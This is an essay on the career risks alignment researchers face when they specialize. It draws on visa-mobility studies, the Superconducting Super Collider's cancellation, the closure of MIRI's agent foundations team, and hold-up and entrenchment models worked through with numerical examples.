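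*Inter-Firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers* (Depew, Norlander and Sørensen, 2017) also found considerable movement between employers, using personnel records from six large Indian technology firms operating in the United States. Movement varied with workers' pay and the state of the economy. These workers had skills that many companies wanted, so their experience may not apply to an alignment theorist with three possible employers.

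Both studies show that H-1B workers can leave their employers, but neither rules out that the visa puts them at a disadvantage. *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow, 2012) estimates that permanent residence raised the annual pay of employer-sponsored immigrants by about $12,000. The study compared immigrants with similar recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences may account for part of the gain.

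A reform in the United Arab Emirates provides a cleaner test, though in a very different labor market. From 2011, it let many migrant workers change employer at the end of a contract without the old employer's permission. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) found that more of these workers changed employer, fewer left the country, and their earnings rose by roughly 10 percent. The reform also reduced demand for new migrants, so it helped workers already in the country but hurt some who wanted to come.

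Visas can also affect which employers people join. *Why Foreign STEM PhDs Are Unlikely to Work for US Technology Startups* (Roach and Skrentny, 2019) found that foreign graduates were about as likely as Americans to apply to start-ups and receive offers, but 56 percent less likely to work at one. Differences in visa sponsorship explained part of the gap. A new alignment organization might lose applicants for the same reason, although a research nonprofit, unlike most start-ups, can avoid the visa lottery.

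None of these studies measures how a specialist fares after her employer closes her research agenda. They mostly describe people who had jobs and could choose when to move, rather than people with 60 days to find a sponsor.

### Sponsorship in AI safety

Alignment employers differ in the visa sponsorship they offer. Anthropic has told applicants that it sponsors visas and employs an immigration lawyer, but cannot get a visa for every candidate or role. METR has advertised jobs for which it could probably sponsor an exempt H-1B. FAR.AI has offered to sponsor staff who work in person and to hire others remotely from most countries. Remote work can let a researcher keep her job after leaving the United States, but it does not help if the employer closes.

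Anthropic has also required its fellows to have their own permission to work. Someone whose visa allows her to work only for her current nonprofit therefore cannot use the fellowship to move into a lab, even if her research is good enough.

These policies show what employers are willing to try, but not how many petitions succeed or how many candidates give up because of the delay. There also seems to be no public count of alignment researchers on sponsored visas, or of those who turned down a job for visa reasons.

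Evidence from AI research more broadly suggests that the problem is common. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Just under half said that a country's immigration policies mattered when they decided where to move, and about a quarter mentioned current immigration difficulties. Professional opportunities mattered to more of them. The survey covered moves between countries, so it does not measure how often a visa stops a researcher from leaving an employer or a research agenda.

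## What specialists did when their program was cancelled

A researcher who is free to work for anyone may still struggle to find a job if her whole program closes at once. This happened to the staff of the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator the United States was building in Texas. Physicists planned to smash protons together in a 54-mile underground ring, partly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why matter has mass. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993. By then the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, and the expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion to at least $11 billion, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

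Congress cancelled the program mainly to save money, not because experiments had shown that the physics was wrong. What happened to the specialists therefore depended more on the market for their skills than on the merits of their research.

### The laboratory's staff

The laboratory had 2,250 employees when Congress voted to cancel the Super Collider and expected to have 963 by the end of March 1994, according to The Battalion's *Super Collider closing forces scientists to discover new jobs in private sector* (1994). It gave the first 346 people 60 days' notice, and a growing number of others resigned. Congress allowed up to 90 days of termination pay, counted from the date of the notice, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), so someone given 60 days' notice might have had only about a month's pay left after her last day.

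The staff included 190 physicists with doctorates. The last one still employed there as a physicist, deputy director Fred Gilman, left for a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University in June 1995, 20 months after the vote, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995). Some of those who left before him had not found jobs.

*Physics Today* also cites an estimate, published in *Science* in October 1994, that about half of the physicists had found work outside physics. That would be roughly 95 people. Some physicists were still working at the laboratory then, so the final number may have been higher. But some would have left physics even if Congress had kept the collider. Without a comparison group, such as physicists at an accelerator that stayed open, we can't tell how many changed fields because of the cancellation.

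Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago, was the most similar American employer, but it took few of the collider's staff. Its director, John Peoples, also supervised the collider's shutdown, so he was well placed to judge them. He said he would hire 18 of the collider's 150 high-energy physicists, although he expected 120 people to leave Fermilab within a few months. (The figure of 190 probably includes other kinds of physicist.) The shortage of jobs therefore seems to have mattered more than any doubt about the applicants. The Department of Energy supported both laboratories, so a specialist could not count on one to hire when the other closed.

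A National Research Council committee called the skilled staff the "most rapidly wasting asset" and recommended keeping 100 key scientists and engineers, with supporting staff, for a new purpose at $20 million to $30 million a year, according to AIP. Some of the best people were already leaving. The Department of Energy did not review proposals for the site until fall 1994, when it considered nine and noted that there was no funding for them. In May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the running costs of a cancer treatment center planned there. By then nearly all the physicists had gone, so even a well-funded new program would have had to recruit again.

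### Skills that other employers wanted

Some of the computer specialists and engineers had good prospects. Dave Lambert, a computer scientist, returned to Schlumberger in January 1994, before the first layoffs took effect. He had worked there for four years before joining the collider. Candy Robinson, a software engineer, and her husband Will, an electrical engineer, expected their skills to make them employable. But they had both left long careers at another laboratory for the collider, so the cancellation threatened both their incomes. A structural engineer named Baldauf started his own firm in 1994, and UConn Today's *Texas Prairie Hides Remnants of Supercollider* (2011) credits his experience on large projects such as the collider.

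The physicists' skills were harder to explain. Jim Dunlea had finished his doctorate in 1987 and worked on one of the collider's particle detectors. He was paid by the University of Rochester, not the laboratory, but he too had to find something else to do. He saw little future in high-energy physics and did not know what he wanted instead. One of his problems, he told Physics Today, "was getting people to understand what you did and what skills you had."

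Dunlea eventually found I-Kinetics, a consulting firm that helped companies use new information systems. Its president had been a physicist. By February 1994, four months after the vote, Dunlea was working through the firm at Fidelity Investments in Boston.

Greenwald's model suggests that people get better offers after a closure than after an ordinary departure, but that would not have solved Dunlea's problem, because an employer could believe he was an excellent physicist and still not see what he could do for its business. The president of I-Kinetics presumably did see it, and Schlumberger already knew what Lambert could do. Both men found work through someone who understood their skills, as many alignment researchers do.

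John McGill, an accelerator physicist, spent a year running the laboratory's computing department while it shut down. Potential employers called him because of what he had learned there about client-server systems, in which users' computers rely on shared central ones. He still saw a few opportunities for accelerator research and wondered whether many physicists had been too gloomy when the project ended.

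George Yost had helped lead the detector project on which Dunlea worked. He then helped manage the laboratory's library until his job ended in April 1995. He kept working for 18 months after the vote, far longer than most of the staff, but was still looking for a permanent physics job that summer. He had taught himself the programming language Visual Basic and planned to support himself with contract work if he could get it.

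In all three cases, the skills that employers wanted, or that the physicist hoped to sell, involved computers. None of the three had found an employer that would pay for his knowledge of detectors or accelerators. These three may not be typical, because a journalist can more easily find people who are still at the site or have an unusual new job than people who have moved away and lost touch. Their stories also do not show what any of them earned.

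Cas Milner, who had worked on the collider for four years, lost all the equity in his Dallas house, according to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*. This loss is part of the cost of moving in the stay-or-leave condition, and it would have been as large for a programmer as for a particle physicist because it didn't depend on skills. Milner found university jobs slow to appear and went to work on Wall Street.

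### University physicists and students

Many of the physicists who worked on the collider were employees of universities or other national laboratories and kept their jobs. At Harvard, the collider was one of four projects in the high-energy physics laboratory, and most professors could turn to other work, according to Hsu in *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*. But Harvard laid off two engineers. Secure university posts protected the professors, even though their skills were narrower and they probably had fewer possible employers than the engineers did.

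Physicists who kept a salary could still lose in other ways. W. Anthony Mann of Tufts University had worked on the collider full-time, and his group was less than three weeks from mass-producing parts for a detector. He could have tried to join the Large Hadron Collider, a less powerful accelerator planned at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. But he did not want to travel constantly to Europe, so he chose to study neutrinos and the possible decay of protons and neutrons, though he recognized that this work was less likely to lead to a breakthrough. His pay would not reflect that loss or a pivot penalty.

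Other university physicists continued much the same research at CERN. Ryszard Stroynowski had left the California Institute of Technology in 1991 to lead a group at Southern Methodist University in Dallas and design a huge magnet for the Texas collider. After the cancellation he stayed with the researchers and students he had recruited, and they designed part of a detector for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

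Stroynowski's specialized skills kept much of their value because another laboratory pursued the same questions. But the European machine did not start running until 2008, and its planners had already assigned much of the early work when the Texas project ended, so there was less room for Americans. A professor could wait for a place and work on the design for years, but a laboratory employee with 60 days' notice needed an income much sooner.

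Most of Harvard's graduate students in physics had not worked on the collider, because it would have taken too long to produce results. After the cancellation they could expect fewer jobs in physics when they graduated, but they did not lose a job or a project. Many accounts of what happened to "the collider's physicists" include these students' choices, so it is easy to confuse the students with the collider's staff.

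### The Wall Street story

According to a popular story, the cancellation sent the collider's physicists to Wall Street, where they designed the complex investments that later contributed to the financial crisis. In *The Superconducting Super Collider, Texas*, the film editor Walter Murch tells an extreme version in which 5,000 of the 10,000 displaced physicists went to CERN and the other 5,000 to Wall Street.

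These numbers cannot describe the laboratory's staff. It had 2,250 employees of all kinds, and only 190 were physicists with doctorates. If half of those physicists left the field and all joined banks, the total would be 95, less than 2 percent of Murch's figure. Murch mentions a plan for 10,000 physicists to work at the collider, as at CERN, so he may have counted people who would have used the machine if the government had finished it. Many of them would have had university jobs to fall back on.

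More modest versions of this claim are easier to believe. The Week's *Editor's Letter* refers only to "some" of the nation's particle physicists. Milner did go to Wall Street, and Murch mentions former physicists who made money in finance and helped pay for a documentary he worked on. Dunlea also worked at a financial company, but he got there through an information systems firm, so his case is weak evidence that banks wanted physicists to design derivatives.

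In *The Legacy of the Super Collider*, Blyth (2013) recalls that two of his Harvard roommates were doctoral students in theoretical physics when Congress cancelled the collider. They saw the academic job market collapsing and joined a large investment bank in New York. They told Blyth that the mathematics of derivatives seemed challenging, which prompted him to leave academia for Wall Street too. He acknowledges that a direct link between the cancellation and the growth of mathematical finance is hard to prove.

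Mann also spoke of recent graduates taking jobs on Wall Street, and thought their training transferred "amazingly readily". The story therefore seems to fit new PhDs better than the collider's staff. New PhDs had general mathematical training that banks could use, and had not yet spent years on one machine. Banks were also building a new field that needed mathematicians, so they might have hired many of these graduates even without the cancellation. There seems to be no published count of the collider's staff who entered finance.

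Even if technology companies eagerly hire new mathematics PhDs, an alignment theorist who has spent ten years on one agenda may get fewer offers, or offers that use only what she knew before she began it. Students' success in finding jobs outside their field shows that their training is useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show what a senior specialist could earn.

### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

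MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team in 2024 was much smaller. MIRI itself survived, but it changed strategy and let the team go. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had begun losing research time while still on salary, because discussions about the team's future took up much of it in the first half of the year. Applications for grants and jobs then took more.

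Demski mainly studies when an AI system that can modify itself would preserve the properties that make it safe. More broadly, he wants to know when one intelligent system can trust another whose actions it cannot predict in detail. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly this work rather than switch topics. This may have been good advice, since changing topics tends to make research less successful, at least at first, but it did not address who would pay for the work.

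He asked readers for monthly donations but did not expect them to become his main income. His highest membership level was at first $50 a month, and he would have needed 167 supporters at that level to raise $100,000 a year. He later replaced his salary with grants and donations for his work in 2025 and 2026, without leaving his subject. In January 2026 he was seeking money for 2027.

Demski also broadened his work. He was interested in using AI to speed up safety research when he left MIRI, and by early 2026 he had written up some ideas closer to machine learning. Someone had offered to try experiments based on them. A theorist can move gradually toward more widely used methods, with a collaborator who supplies some of the missing skills.

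His account does not cover what happened to the rest of the team. A researcher who takes a software job and stops writing about alignment may leave no public trace, and so is harder to follow than one who publishes and asks for donations. We therefore cannot infer from Demski's success how his colleagues fared, or how likely another theorist would be to get funding. MIRI also kept no similar team open whose members we could compare with him.

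The physicists had more possible employers than Demski did, including Fermilab, CERN and many universities, but they were all looking for jobs at once. Demski faced less competition but had few places to apply. ARC had already stopped hiring theorists, and Resolution did not launch until two years after he left MIRI. His skills would have given him a better outside option in 2026.

Building a collider also gave physicists more chances to learn skills that other industries wanted. McGill could talk to employers about computer networks, whereas someone who works mainly on definitions and proofs may have to learn marketable skills in their own time. Demski might still have found other work. He applied for jobs but did not report what offers he received, so we cannot tell how much he gave up by continuing his research.

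Even the physicists differed in how willing they were to leave the subject. Dunlea was ready to give up physics and had other work within four months, while Yost was still hoping for a physics job after 21 months. Demski also wanted to stay in his field, but his research required little more than a salary, whereas Yost's required a machine that cost billions of dollars and an organization to run it. A few donors could therefore keep Demski's research going even when almost nobody would hire him to do it.

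## Why researchers may hold back from agenda-specific skills

A researcher who fears ending up like the collider's detector specialists might join an agenda but spend her learning time on skills that other employers would also pay for. In one economic model, she has a reason to do this even if the agenda is certain to continue.

### How hold-up works

Suppose an institute hires a researcher to work on a mathematical theory that no other organization uses. Learning it thoroughly would take years that she could have spent on engineering or publications. She would like the institute to promise her higher pay in return, but such a promise is hard to write into a contract. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9*, gives two possible reasons why contracts leave things out. A court may be unable to observe what matters, such as how well she understands the theory, and the two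 sides may be unable to list everything that could happen later.

A researcher cannot get back the years she spends learning her institute's theory. Because nobody else would pay for the skill, the institute can then offer her only part of what her work is worth. If she expects this hold-up, she learns less of the theory than would be best for her and the institute together. The institute loses too, even if its managers would have treated her fairly, because they could not assure her of that beforehand.

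Economists first studied the problem mostly in other settings. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) considers companies that depend on each other's specialized equipment. One solution it examines is for one company to buy the other, but an institute cannot buy a researcher. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) studies a firm whose investment is at risk when it bargains with a union. Hart and Moore (1990) helped develop the idea that bargaining power depends on who owns the assets that both sides need.

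### The model in numbers

Let e be the effort she puts into learning the theory. It costs her e²/2 and raises the value of her work on the agenda by 10e. Each unit of effort costs more than the last, and at e = 10 a little more effort would cost as much as it adds. The net gain is therefore highest at e = 10, where her work is worth 100 and the learning costs 50, leaving a net gain of 50.

If the skill is worthless elsewhere and she gets half its value in later bargaining, she receives 5e, so she chooses e = 5 and the net gain is 37.5. If 60 percent of the skill's value carries over to other employers, they would pay her 6e. She can bargain for that plus half of the remaining 4e, or 8e in total, so she chooses e = 8 and the net gain is 48.

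| | Effort | Net gain | Researcher's part | Employer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best level, if she keeps the full return | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half the return, skill useless elsewhere | 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 60 percent of the value portable | 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |

Portability raises the total but lowers the employer's share from 25 to 16. The employer would prefer the narrower skill unless the researcher accepted lower starting pay in exchange for the portable one. Any pay cut between 9 and 19.5 would leave both better off.

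The model also predicts that she will choose a portable skill even when a narrow one would serve the research better. Suppose she could learn a general method that is just as hard to learn but produces only 8e, on the agenda or anywhere else. She would keep the whole return, choose e = 8 and gain 32. The narrow skill would give her only 12.5, so she picks the general method, even though the narrow skill would have produced a larger total net gain (37.5 rather than 32).

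The figures of 8 and 48 assume that she could earn 6e elsewhere while she negotiated. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) mainly uses a different bargaining rule, in which an outside job matters only if it pays more than her share of the total. Her share would be half of 10e, or 5e, so an outside offer of 6e would set her pay at 6e. She would then choose 6 instead of 8, and the net gain would be 42 instead of 48. Under this rule, a skill that was 40 percent portable would be no better for her than one that was useless elsewhere.

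### Giving the researcher a larger share

An employer could reduce hold-up by giving the researcher more bargaining power. If she received 80 percent of the value of a skill that was useless elsewhere, she would choose 8, just as she does when the skill is 60 percent portable. But the employer would then keep only 16. Acemoglu points out that an employer maximizing its own profit rather than the total will never give her everything. With these numbers, its profit is highest when it gives her half.

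Taking more than half would also hurt the employer. If it kept 80 percent, she would choose 2, and the employer would earn 16. Grout found a similar limit for unions, which are worse off if their power exceeds a critical level. A nonprofit that values the research for its own sake has a reason to give her more than half.

An institute could strengthen a researcher's bargaining position by letting her keep control of something it needs. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the example of an outside expert whose project for a client also yields a useful by-product. If the contract does not cover the by-product, the expert can refuse to hand it over and may be able to sell it to someone else. If the expert were an employee, the client would own it. An institute could let a researcher keep the rights to software she writes for the agenda, but this would help her only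 if the institute still needed the software or someone else could use it.

### When the agenda ends for good reasons

An agenda may also end because its results are disappointing or a better approach appears. The researcher's narrow skill then loses its value even though nobody is exploiting her. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the agenda ends before she can use what she has learned. The expected value of a skill that is useless elsewhere falls from 10e to 6e, so the best level of effort is now 6. She expects to receive 0.6 × 5e, or 3e, so she chooses an effort of 3.

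| | Best level of effort | Level she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda certain to continue, skill useless elsewhere | 10 | 5 |
| Agenda certain to continue, 60 percent portable | 10 | 8 |
| 40 percent chance of closure, skill useless elsewhere | 6 | 3 |
| 40 percent chance of closure, 60 percent portable | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Some of her caution is therefore efficient. If an employer persuaded her to choose 10 despite the risk, the expected net gain would be 10, compared with 18 at the best level of 6. The inefficient part is the drop from 6 to 3, which hold-up causes. Competition from a second institute that used the theory would close most of that gap, but would not protect her if both institutes abandoned the theory.

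She could also wait to see whether the agenda survives, and learn the skill to the best level only if it does. Her expected net gain would then be 0.6 × 50, or 30, instead of 18, so waiting would be worthwhile if the delay reduced that gain by less than 12. But somebody has to learn a theory before anyone can find out whether it works, so if all the researchers waited, the agenda might never get a fair test.

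### Contracts and severance

A long contract can protect a researcher's income, but a guaranteed salary doesn't reward her for learning agenda-specific skills. If she will earn $200,000 a year for five years whatever she knows, she has no financial reason to learn the agenda's theory.

Fixed pay works better when the employer provides the training, because the employer then keeps the extra value. But the employer also needs to stop the researcher from leaving for a better offer. Kessler and Lülfesmann describe a German revenue service program that trains future tax officials for three years and charges them about 25,000 marks if they leave within five years of finishing. Courts are often reluctant to enforce such penalties, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether someone resigned or was forced out. Shares that vest over time can have a similar effect to a penalty.

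Severance pay can protect her if the agenda closes, but a fixed sum would not change how much she learns, because she would get it either way. If the institute instead promised her severance worth 5e, the same as her share if the agenda continued, she would choose e = 5, and the expected net gain would rise from 13.5 to 17.5, close to the maximum of 18. Severance in proportion to salary would have a similar effect if her salary reflects her skill. But if she received the full 10e whether or not the agenda survived, she would ignore the risk of closure and learn too much, choosing e = 10. High severance also makes it more expensive for the institute to close an agenda that has failed.

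### Promotion rules

A worker won't learn a skill specific to her employer without the promise of higher pay, but once she has learned it, the employer can save money by claiming that she hasn't. Prendergast (1993), in *The Role of Promotion in Inducing Specific Human Capital Acquisition*, based a solution on the idea that an employer may be able to commit to a salary for a job even if it cannot commit to a reward for a skill.

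Suppose learning the theory costs a researcher 20, and her output depends on her job as follows.

| | Ordinary job | Lead job |
|---|---|---|
| Has not learned the theory | 100 | 80 |
| Has learned the theory | 110 | 150 |

The institute announces that the lead job pays 30 more. Promoting her adds 40 to her output if she has learned the theory but reduces it if she hasn't, so the institute gains by promoting her only if she learns. She can therefore count on the promotion if she learns, and the extra 30 is more than the 20 that learning costs her.

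This works only if the skill is much more useful in the lead job. If a trained person produced 125 there instead of 150, promoting her would add only 15 to her output. The institute would pay at most 15 more to promote her, but she would need at least 20 more to learn the skill. She would therefore not learn it, even though doing so would raise her output from 100 to 125. A small team in which senior and junior researchers do much the same work may have this problem. Promotion to lead an agenda is also worth little if the institute then closes the agenda.

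Kahn and Huberman (1988), in *Two-sided Uncertainty and "Up-or-Out" Contracts*, analyzed a rule under which the employer must either give the worker a high wage by a set date or dismiss her. The rule does not require different jobs, and it stops the employer from keeping her at a low wage by understating what she is worth. If she could earn 100 elsewhere and would produce 125 after learning the theory, a wage of 122 covers her learning cost of 20 and leaves the institute a profit of 3.

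However, people who make the same effort do not all become equally good. If she learned the theory but produced only 115, the institute would dismiss her, even though she would produce only 100 anywhere else. Gibbons notes that ordinary promotion avoids this waste, because people who miss a promotion can stay and use what they have learned. An up-or-out rule is therefore risky for an institute with few specialists, since it may have to dismiss one who is still more useful there than anywhere else.

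### Reputation

An employer that expects to recruit for many years may reward specialists so that future staff will trust it. In a model that Gibbons describes, an employer pays a promised bonus only if the bonus is no larger than V/r, where V is its expected yearly profit from continued cooperation and r is its discount rate.

If staff trust is worth $5,000 a year to an institute with a discount rate of 5 percent, the institute can credibly promise a bonus of up to $100,000. Adding a 20 percent chance each year that the relationship will end raises the effective discount rate to about 31 percent and lowers the limit to $16,000. So an institute that depends on short grants may be unable to make a credible promise, even if its managers are honest.

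An employer's reputation also tends to fail as a safeguard when specialists most need it. IBM promised for decades not to lay anyone off, but abandoned the pledge after personal computers and workstations reduced demand for its mainframes. An institute faces the same pressure to break its promises when a research agenda loses support. Managers may want to offer staff a new arrangement, but Gibbons observes that this often looks like breaking the old one.

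### Mixing general and specific training

Kessler and Lülfesmann found that general training can make an employer more willing to pay for specific training. Suppose a researcher's general skills would produce 40 anywhere, and her specific skills add 60 at the institute. She earns half of the total, 50, because that is more than she could earn elsewhere. The institute would keep only half the benefit of any further training.

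If her general skills produced 80, half of the new total of 140 would be 70, but other employers would offer her 80. The institute would have to match that offer, and its profit would be the 60 from her specific skills. It would also keep the whole benefit of a little more specific training, because her pay would now depend on what she could earn elsewhere.

The result also helps explain why employers pay for general training. Kessler and Lülfesmann cite a survey of evening business students at Berkeley. Employers paid at least some of the tuition for about 80 percent of them. Students who had worked for their company longer received more support, as the theory predicts if they had more specific skills. But employers also know their long-serving staff better, which could explain the same pattern.

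The theory does not hold if the researcher can take a temporary job elsewhere during negotiations, as in the calculation that gave 8 and 48. It also assumes that the employer provides the training. If she has to learn the agenda's theory in her own time, strong general skills could discourage her from doing so, because once outside offers set her pay at 80, she gains nothing by raising her specific output from 60 to 70. An institute that teaches its staff general engineering should therefore also give them paid time to learn its own methods.

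### Promising never to change the agenda

An organization can encourage specialization by committing to a single line of work. *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1994) models firms that benefit from giving up other profitable activities because their employees then work harder to improve the main one.

Committing to an agenda would encourage the researcher to learn more, but the institute would lose the option to redirect the work after a failure. In the example with a 40 percent risk, suppose the institute promises to continue the agenda and pay the researcher her usual share even if the work fails. She learns more, and the expected net gain from her skill rises by 4, from 13.5 to 17.5. But if redirection after a failure would have been worth 20, the institute gives up a 40 percent chance of that, an expected loss of 8. The promise would be worthwhile only if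 redirection were worth less than 10, which is hard to know before the agenda has failed.

Promising to keep an agenda whatever its results may also remove a useful incentive. Mailath, Nocke and Postlewaite (2003), in *Business Strategy, Human Capital, and Managerial Incentives*, considered a manager whose skills would be less useful if the firm changed strategy, and who therefore works harder to avoid a failure that would lead to that change. In their numerical example, the owner has to promise to pay him about 378 for two successes in a row if failure would bring a new strategy, but 422 if the strategy will stay the same regardless. A similar threat is riskier in research, because a specialist may protect her agenda by reporting its results too favorably.

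### How well the model fits researchers

None of these papers tests whether researchers learn fewer narrow skills because they fear hold-up. The model also concerns learning that workers can choose to avoid, but Acemoglu notes that they may acquire specific skills simply by doing their jobs. Timaeus, for example, hires people without deep knowledge of its theory who then use it at work, and they could hardly avoid learning it without doing their jobs badly. A researcher may also want to learn the theory because it interests her, or because being hard to replace would strengthen her bargaining position.

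A preference for portable skills would be weak evidence of hold-up. Alignment employers mostly want people who can run experiments, so a newcomer has good reason to learn general engineering even if she trusts every employer. Mentors who advise her to build broadly useful skills may be thinking of this demand, or of the chance that an agenda will fail.

A better test would be whether researchers learn more agenda-specific skills when a second employer starts hiring for their agenda. Competition should raise their share of the return on those skills, so they should specialize more if hold-up had discouraged them. Resolution's launch in 2026 gave some theorists a second employer, but Resolution shares a major funder with Timaeus, so the theorists' risk from closure may have changed less.

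## Why specialized staff may defend an agenda, and the power they have to

A researcher who learns an agenda's narrow skills has something to lose if the agenda ends. Whether this affects the organization also depends on her influence over that decision. A junior theorist may have a great deal to lose but no say in the matter, while an engineer who maintains everyone's code may have a lot of influence but less to lose, because she has several job offers.

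### What staff stand to lose

A specialist whose work is redirected can lose the extra pay her narrow skill earned, even if she keeps her job. She may earn it back by learning the new work, but she can't be sure she will be good at it.

That uncertainty can lead a group to oppose a change that would benefit most of its members, as Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose an institute with ten researchers considers moving from theory to experiments. Four already run experiments and know they would gain. Of the six theorists, two would turn out to be good experimenters and four would not, but nobody knows which.

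| | People | Gain or loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters | 4 | +5 | +20 |
| Theorists who would do well | 2 | +5 | +10 |
| Theorists who would do badly | 4 | −4 | −16 |
| Whole group | 10 | | +14 |

Each theorist has a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 and a two-in-three chance of losing 4, so each expects to lose 1. All six therefore oppose the change, although it would benefit six of the ten staff and yield 14 in total. They judge the odds correctly and are not especially afraid of risk. If they knew in advance which two of them would gain, those two would join the experimenters and the change would have majority support.

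Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade policy. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. It had been hard to predict beforehand which firms would benefit.

People can also agree to a change that most of them later regret, because they don't know in advance who will lose. Suppose two people in a group of ten know they will each gain 5. Of the other eight, two will each gain 20 and six will each lose 4, but none of them knows which outcome they will get. Each of the eight expects to gain 2 on average, so everyone agrees to the change, and six end up worse off. Those six then know they have lost and can press to reverse it. When a group rejects a change, nobody learns who would have gained, so the group has no new reason to reconsider. Over time,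 this favors whatever the group is already doing.

A later comment on the paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that a change can create its own supporters, because people move into the activities it rewards and then want to keep it. Theorists who spend a year learning experimental methods may likewise defend the new agenda, including some who would have opposed it had they known how they would fare. Their later approval is therefore weak evidence that they would have agreed beforehand.

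In the ten-person group, the six winners gain 30 and could compensate the four losers by paying them 4 each. But once the change has happened, the winners are a majority and may break their promise to pay. Paying each theorist slightly more than 1 in advance avoids this problem and costs a little over 6, less than half of the total gain. A trial period might also show who would do well, but a theorist may need months of training before she can tell, just as people in Fernandez and Rodrik's full model find out how well they would do in a new sector only after paying part of the cost of moving.

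Research groups seldom vote, but the argument requires only that the number of people on each side matters more than how much each person has at stake. A director who knew the figures in the table and could ignore objections would make the change. In practice she depends on her staff for information and cooperation, which gives some of them power over the decision.

### How people become hard to replace

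Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, studied managers who use the employer's money to make themselves hard to replace, which economists call entrenchment. A manager who spends someone else's money has a reason to invest too much in whatever suits her own skills. The hold-up model describes the opposite problem, in which a researcher learns too little of a narrow skill because she has to use her own time to learn it.

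In their model, a manager's pay depends on how much more the organization would produce under her than under the best available replacement. Suppose the leader of a research agenda can start three or four projects at a cost of 10 each. A replacement would get 75 percent as much from them, and the leader can bargain for half the difference.

| | Three projects | Four projects |
|---|---|---|
| Value of results under the present leader | 52 | 60 |
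| Value of results under a replacement | 39 | 45 |
| Money spent | 30 | 40 |
| Value minus money spent | 22 | 20 |
| Leader's pay | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Left for the institute | 15.5 | 12.5 |

The fourth project costs 10 and adds only 8, but the leader prefers to start it because it raises her pay by 1. The institute loses 3, of which 2 is waste and 1 goes to the leader. She may take her reward as freedom to choose her own projects rather than as salary. The waste can be much larger than her gain, which is one reason Shleifer and Vishny thought entrenchment could be costly even where managers' pay is modest.

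The fourth project also makes redirection harder. Suppose the institute can't recover the money it has spent, and a new agenda would be worth 50 to it. After three projects, continuing the old agenda is worth 45.5 (52 minus the leader's pay), so the institute should switch. After four, continuing is worth 52.5, so it should stay. The leader has made staying the better choice by spending the money first. The institute is comparing only future results, so it isn't making the sunk-cost error.

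In the model, owning shares in the company restrains managers because they bear part of the loss. A nonprofit has no shares, but caring about its work may restrain its leader in the same way. In the example, she would turn down the fourth project if she valued each unit left for the institute at more than a third of a unit of her own pay.

Shleifer and Vishny also suggested that employers give each division a fixed budget, which slows its spending until employers can see some results. This delays good projects too. Generous severance pay could make managers less anxious to protect their jobs.

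An employee can have power without controlling a budget. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) uses the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi as its main example. When investors tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, he left and took many executives and some important clients with him. The investors had legal rights over the company, but Saatchi had power because the executives and clients had specialized around his talent. They were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

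The theory behind this example comes from *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), which argues that an employer can encourage people to specialize by giving them access to something critical, and that this may work better than giving them ownership. Access makes people powerful only if they learn to use it well. A frontier lab that lets a researcher work with an unreleased model gives her a chance to become the person who understands it best. If she does, the lab needs her, but she also needs the lab, because she can't take the model with her.

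Specializing can therefore increase someone else's power. Theorists who spend years on a founder's ideas may have few other options, which makes them loyal and makes the founder harder to remove. Rajan and Zingales compare such employees to "Praetorian guards", who make the organization large enough to discourage others from leaving to compete with it.

### How this could work in a research group

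These models are about companies, and nobody seems to have tested them on alignment organizations. But research staff often have the same opportunities.

Researchers usually propose their own projects. Shleifer and Vishny describe a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish. A research leader who starts the next stage of her theory before the last one has been assessed would be in a similar position, and her director would never find a convenient time to stop the work.

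Knowledge that nobody writes down has a similar effect. Shleifer and Vishny's example is a secretary who keeps files in a way that nobody else can follow. On a research team, only one person may know why earlier experiments failed or which parts of a proof are shaky. This need not be deliberate, since writing documentation is dull and rarely helps anyone's career. A manager could find out more about whether it is deliberate by giving that person paid time to write documentation and seeing whether they do.

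Shleifer and Vishny thought that hiring more staff did little to entrench a manager, because her successor could dismiss them. But they also argued that a manager can win employees' loyalty with promises that depend on her staying, so some would leave if she left. A research leader who hires people trained in her own theory gains colleagues who share her interest in continuing it. If the ten-person institute hired two more theorists with the same prospects as the first six, eight of its twelve staff would oppose the change. A leader who hires through trusted colleagues could also end up with a like-minded team without intending to.

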